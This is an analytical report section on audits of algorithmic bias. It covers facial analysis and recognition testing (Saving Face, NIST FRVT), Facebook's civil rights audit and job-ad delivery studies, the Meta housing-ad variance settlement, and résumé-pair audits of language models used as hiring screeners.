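*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence because it used different photographs. It tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. In gender classification, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.50 at Amazon and 19.10 at Clarifai, which no earlier study had audited. Microsoft's improvement was therefore not confined to parliamentary portraits, though all three companies may have trained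 their products on pictures of famous people.

The improvement did not extend to other tasks. When the same products estimated people's ages, the gaps were 29.47 points at Microsoft and 29.10 at Amazon, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors test in public. In their own data, however, Clarifai had a much smaller age gap (11.21 points) without having been audited for anything. Still, a buyer in 2019 would have been wrong to conclude from the good gender results that the whole package worked equally well for everyone. NIST now tests age estimation too, and differences between groups are falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

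### What the companies' procedures would have shown

The first audit also prompted changes in governance. In March 2018 Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI and ethics, and in May IBM published its "Principles for Trust and Transparency". A reviewer assessing IBM's processes that summer could have credited the company with written principles while its product still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

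A more thorough process review might have caught the problem early. After the first audit, the head of quality assurance at one company told Buolamwini that the company had not tested darker-skinned faces because that would have taken more effort than was needed to sell the product. At other companies, junior staff had seen signs of trouble, but senior managers had not made it a priority. A reviewer who asked for test results by skin type would have learned that there were none, but only a test could have shown whether the error rate was 2% or 35%.

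Raji and colleagues, three of whom had worked on one or both of the earlier audits, argue that "Auditing outcomes is not enough". They cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more tax after auditors began to examine their internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted. This evidence concerns tax audits, in which the company prepares the documents under review. Raji and colleagues also cite Clarifai's celebrity recognition software, which could name 10,000 people, 74% of whom they identified as white. An accuracy test on a fixed set of famous faces would not have revealed this choice of people.

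IBM responded to Gender Shades by building a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. Neither the people pictured nor those who had uploaded the photographs had agreed to this use, and an accuracy test can't show how a company obtained its data.

### Amazon's objections

IBM welcomed the research. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that an IBM representative described a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini and that Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon called the second audit misleading. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, explained the company's objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

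His main objection was that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which guesses an attribute such as gender from one picture, rather than facial recognition, which compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Police use facial recognition to look for suspects. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the news coverage. An open letter signed by 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, replied that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Bias in one system is a reason to test the other, but it doesn't show what the test would find.

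Wood also complained that the auditors had not reported a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores an answer. Amazon recommended 99% for police work. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, said it set no threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. A threshold can also hide a disparity. IBM's software gave lower confidence scores for darker-skinned women than for the other groups, so a strict threshold would turn many of its errors about them into missing answers.

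Third, he said Amazon had improved the product in November 2018, after the retest but before its publication in January. If so, being publicly named in January cannot have caused that improvement, though Amazon could have read the first audit. Buolamwini replied that customers may keep using old versions and asked how many had switched.

Finally, Wood reported two tests by Amazon. In one, the new version showed no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups on more than 12,000 images. In the other, the software compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and made no false matches at the 99% threshold. The first result may well be right, since Raji and colleagues found a gap of only half a point later that year. But Amazon published neither the images nor the error rates for each group, so outsiders could not check the result. Amazon also did not say how many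 correct matches the software missed in the second test, which matters because a system can avoid false matches by rarely declaring a match.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST supplied the missing test in December 2019. The agency agreed with Amazon that the gender studies had not evaluated face recognition and that people had wrongly cited them as evaluations of it. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. The developers submitted their algorithms voluntarily. NIST could not test Amazon's because, according to Wood, it could run only in Amazon's own cloud.

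A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Some of the most accurate programs for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

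The researchers who defended the audit were right to suspect face recognition, but the gender results could not have shown that the large differences were in false positives, or that East Asians were among those most affected.

Large differences remain in NIST's newer figures. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results up to March 2025, compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. Across the ten best-performing algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) reports that, among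 men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 Polish pairs and one in 1,550 Ghanaian pairs at the same threshold.

These ratios are uncertain. Country of birth is a rough proxy for race, and countries differ in their cameras and in how often photographs have the wrong name, which makes a correct match look false. The chief scientist of one large vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Overall accuracy has also improved, and by 2025 the best miss rate in one of NIST's tests had fallen to a third of its 2020 level. A large ratio between two tiny error rates may not matter for unlocking a phone, but a police search may compare one face with millions of others, so even a tiny error rate can produce false matches.

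In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap in gender-labeling errors between groups two years earlier, so better results had not settled whether police should have the technology.

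Other vendors continued to supply police with face recognition software. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to false matches, and most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. NIST advises operators to measure a system's accuracy on their own images. This is hard to do for surveillance pictures because nobody has a large collection of them in which each person's identity and background are known.

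## Audits of advertising and language models, 2019 to 2026

From 2018 to 2020, a civil rights team reviewed Facebook's policies and products while outside researchers measured who saw the ads on its platform. This is the closest case to a direct comparison between process review and outcome testing.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

In May 2018, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) invited the civil liberties advocate Laura Murphy to lead the audit. She worked with lawyers from Relman Colfax and consulted more than 100 civil rights organisations. The audit was not external, because Facebook had invited the auditors and assigned staff to support them.

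The main changes to advertising came from a legal settlement. Civil rights groups had sued Facebook for letting advertisers exclude people from housing, job and credit ads by race, age or gender. The progress report of *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy, 2019) lists five commitments the company made when it settled in March 2019. Facebook would require US advertisers of housing, jobs and credit to use a separate system without targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. It would also make advertisers promise not to discriminate, publish a searchable library of housing ads, train key staff in fair housing law, and study algorithmic bias with outside experts.

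Most of these changes dealt with what advertisers could choose. They did not change ad delivery, in which the platform decides who in the advertiser's chosen audience sees an ad. Murphy's 2019 report does mention a study arguing that Facebook steered ads towards certain groups even when advertisers used no targeting. For that study, *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) advertised jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences balanced by gender and race, but Facebook showed the ads to unbalanced groups within them.

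A year later Murphy (2020), in the final report of *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, wrote that the changes had not resolved concerns about delivery. She cited another outside study and complained that Facebook's workshops and roundtables on the subject lacked urgency. The review relied on other people's tests to flag the problem and reported no measurement of delivery of its own.

Murphy did learn things that outsiders could not. Facebook had built a tool, the Fairness Flow, to check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. She found that teams could choose whether to use it and had applied it only a few times. She could not say whether such pilots worked, partly because they were new and she lacked full access to the details. She recommended that Facebook make its fairness guidance mandatory and test its models regularly.

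### Paired job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

In February 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn for *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They wanted to rule out a defence that was still available for the lumberjack ads. US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, so Facebook could have argued that it showed those ads to men because more men were qualified.

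They therefore advertised jobs in pairs. Both jobs in a pair needed similar qualifications, but the existing workforces differed by gender.

| Job | Employer or trade with more men | Employer or trade with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) | Instacart (over 50% female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff female) | Netflix (35% of technical staff female) |
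| Sales associate | Car dealership (17.9% female across the trade) | Jeweller (62% female across the trade) |

The researchers ran both ads at the same time and aimed them at the same people, so that qualifications, time spent online and competition from other advertisers would affect both equally. If women made up a larger share of the Instacart ad's audience than of the Domino's ad's, the difference had to come from how the platform treated the two ads.

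The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list gender. Facebook tells advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad, but LinkedIn reports only their county. For LinkedIn, the researchers uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, then inferred viewers' gender from their county. They ran each pair of ads with three different audiences, for nine trials on each platform. The ads cost about $5,000.

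On Facebook, all nine trials showed a statistically significant difference, and delivery followed the existing gender mix of the workforces. In these trials, the researchers had asked Facebook to reach people likely to respond, as an employer probably would. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each job. The advertiser's request can therefore explain only part of the skew. Facebook's restrictions on targeting had been in force for more than a year by then.

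One of the nine LinkedIn trials barely reached statistical significance, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the skew in that trial. If the platform had no skew, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹), so this result is weak evidence of skew.

The LinkedIn result is also weaker than "no skew" suggests. In one of the driver trials, women accounted for 233 of the 474 views of the Domino's ad for which the researchers could infer gender (49.2%), and for 232 of 426 views of the Instacart ad (54.5%). To test such a gap, they divided it by its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it:

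Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares of women, s is the share across both ads, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. The result is 0.053/0.033, or about 1.6, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. With samples of this size, a gap must be at least about 6.5 percentage points to be significant, so a single trial could easily miss a real gap of five points. LinkedIn also withheld the location for 31% to 44% of views in the trials with that audience. The audit is good evidence against a large skew on LinkedIn, but not against a moderate one.

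On both platforms the researchers measured outputs, meaning who saw the ads. They did not measure who applied or who got the job.

A clean audit result also goes out of date. LinkedIn's result, for example, describes its ad system as it was in February 2021. That year, Metaxa and colleagues defined an algorithm audit as querying an algorithm repeatedly and systematically to infer from its answers how it works. They contrasted this with a test that software passes or fails, and they argued for repeating audits because companies keep changing their systems. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and the short life of results among the weaknesses of current audits.

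### A settlement with measured targets

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in both the targeting and delivery of housing ads. The charge predated both delivery studies described above, so they did not prompt it. The Justice Department took over the case, then sued Meta and settled in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads.

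The settlement measures delivery by what it calls variance. For each group of people, Meta takes the group's share of all the ad views that the advertiser's chosen audience received over the previous 30 days, and compares it with the group's share of views of the ad in question:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get half of the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads, and variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Meta estimates race from people's surnames and ZIP codes. To meet the targets, it built a Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers an advertiser's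 bids while the ad is running.

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, checks the figures every four months. It verified that Meta had met the targets for May to August 2024. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, so Meta's duty to meet the targets has lapsed unless the parties extended it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used six ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, and measured delivery by race and by gender with three audiences for each, which gave 36 pairs.

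Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the label. With the label, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers could not see the expected shares Meta uses, so they estimated them from the ads' average delivery with the system on. Some of the low variance therefore comes from the method, because ads tend to lie close to their own average. But an ad for a hair product that appeals mostly to Black women and a golf ad that appeals mostly to white men reached similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system works.

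With the system on, however, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing the budget equally among four groups and running a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money.

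Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black, compared with 55% to 60% with a job or credit label and 60% to 65% with no label. The test covered a single ad design, but it suggests that the voluntary extension changed the audience much less than the version the court required for housing ads.

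Measured targets can also be badly chosen. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. The settlement also gives every ad the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the target for race, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it has done so.

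### Testing the users as well

In 2023 Lam and colleagues proposed the sociotechnical audit, which tests both an algorithm and how users respond when the algorithm's behaviour changes. They used it to examine the claim that targeted ads suit the people who see them. For one week they recorded the ads that 244 people received while browsing. In the second week they paired these people at random and swapped the ads within each pair.

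Average interest in the ads fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a 7-point scale, so the targeting matched people's interests to some extent. But after a week of exposure, their interest in their partner's ads had risen by 16.9%.

People prefer the ads targeted to them partly out of habit. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed this because it would have recorded only which ads each person received. A single questionnaire could have confirmed the preference, but it would not have shown that habit contributed to it. When an advertising company says that users prefer targeted ads, that preference is partly a result of the company having already shown them those ads.

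The effect is modest, though. If the 16.9% rise started from 2.74, interest recovered about 0.46 of the 1.15 points lost, and one week is too short to tell whether it would have kept rising. The results also exclude 39% of the 402 people who began the study. If those who found the unfamiliar ads most irritating were the most likely to quit, the results would overstate how easily people adapt.

### Language models as recruiters

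Audit studies of language models have returned to using résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from eight companies with pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for their names. The researchers created four pairs for each of a set of real entry-level job postings, then told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and all but a few judged 48,048 for gender.

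The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for five of the models. A positive gap means that white or male names got more interviews, and a negative gap means that Black or female names did.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

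GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. An experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

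An employer who relied on the 2023 result would therefore have worried about the wrong group a year later. But the reversal rests on a single model from 2023, so it may reflect GPT-3.5-turbo more than 2023 models in general. The models also received only the employer, job title, place and date of each posting, not a description of the work, and Gao and colleagues switched off the reasoning of the GPT-5 models, so an employer's own system may behave differently. In June 2026 a US judge allowed a class action to proceed against Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use. To test that product from outside, researchers would probably have to send real employers applications from invented people, as economists did two decades ago.

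Another large audit, by Wilson and Caliskan in 2024, had contrary results. Three models scored sets of 80 equally qualified candidates against job descriptions. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports 39,814 combinations and about 9 million scores. The models favoured white names in 85% of the tests and female names in 11%. Unlike those in Gao and colleagues' study, these models turn texts into numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match the job description. An employer can't assume that a result for one kind of model holds for the other, even if both came out in the same year.

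### Causes and rare failures

Critics object that black-box audits cannot explain why a system behaves as it does. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, the later stage in which companies shape a model's behaviour, but their data don't test this. Researchers could test it by giving the same pairs to a model before and after post-training. Outsiders could do this themselves for some models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, because the earlier version is also available, but for most commercial models they would need the company's help.

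The skew in Facebook's job ads raises the same difficulty. Meta's ad auction scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a score for the ad's quality. Meta's software sets these values and shows none of them to the advertiser. An auditor who could see them for the Domino's and Instacart ads could check whether the estimated chance of a response caused the skew. Without them, outsiders can show that delivery differs but not which part of the auction is responsible. Rudin and colleagues faced a similar limit when they could not fully reconstruct the COMPAS formula.

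Rare failures are harder for outsiders to rule out. If a model never makes a certain mistake in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 24,024 trials, that is about 125 mistakes per million applications. Even this limit holds only for applications like those in the test. Every applicant in Gao and colleagues' study had a tidy profile and sought an entry-level job in the United States, so a failure that affects only people with foreign degrees, for example, could go unnoticed however many pairs the researchers ran.

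These are reasons to give auditors more access, but not to give up testing. Guidehouse and the outside researchers examined the same Meta system with different kinds of access. Guidehouse saw figures on real housing ads across the platform, which no outsider could collect. But it ran no ads of its own and received no data on costs, so it could not find that the system made ads more expensive. The outside researchers found this with $20 ads, but they had to guess the expected shares, which Meta could have given them. They recommend giving auditors both privacy-protected access to the auction's internal values and the means to run experiments.
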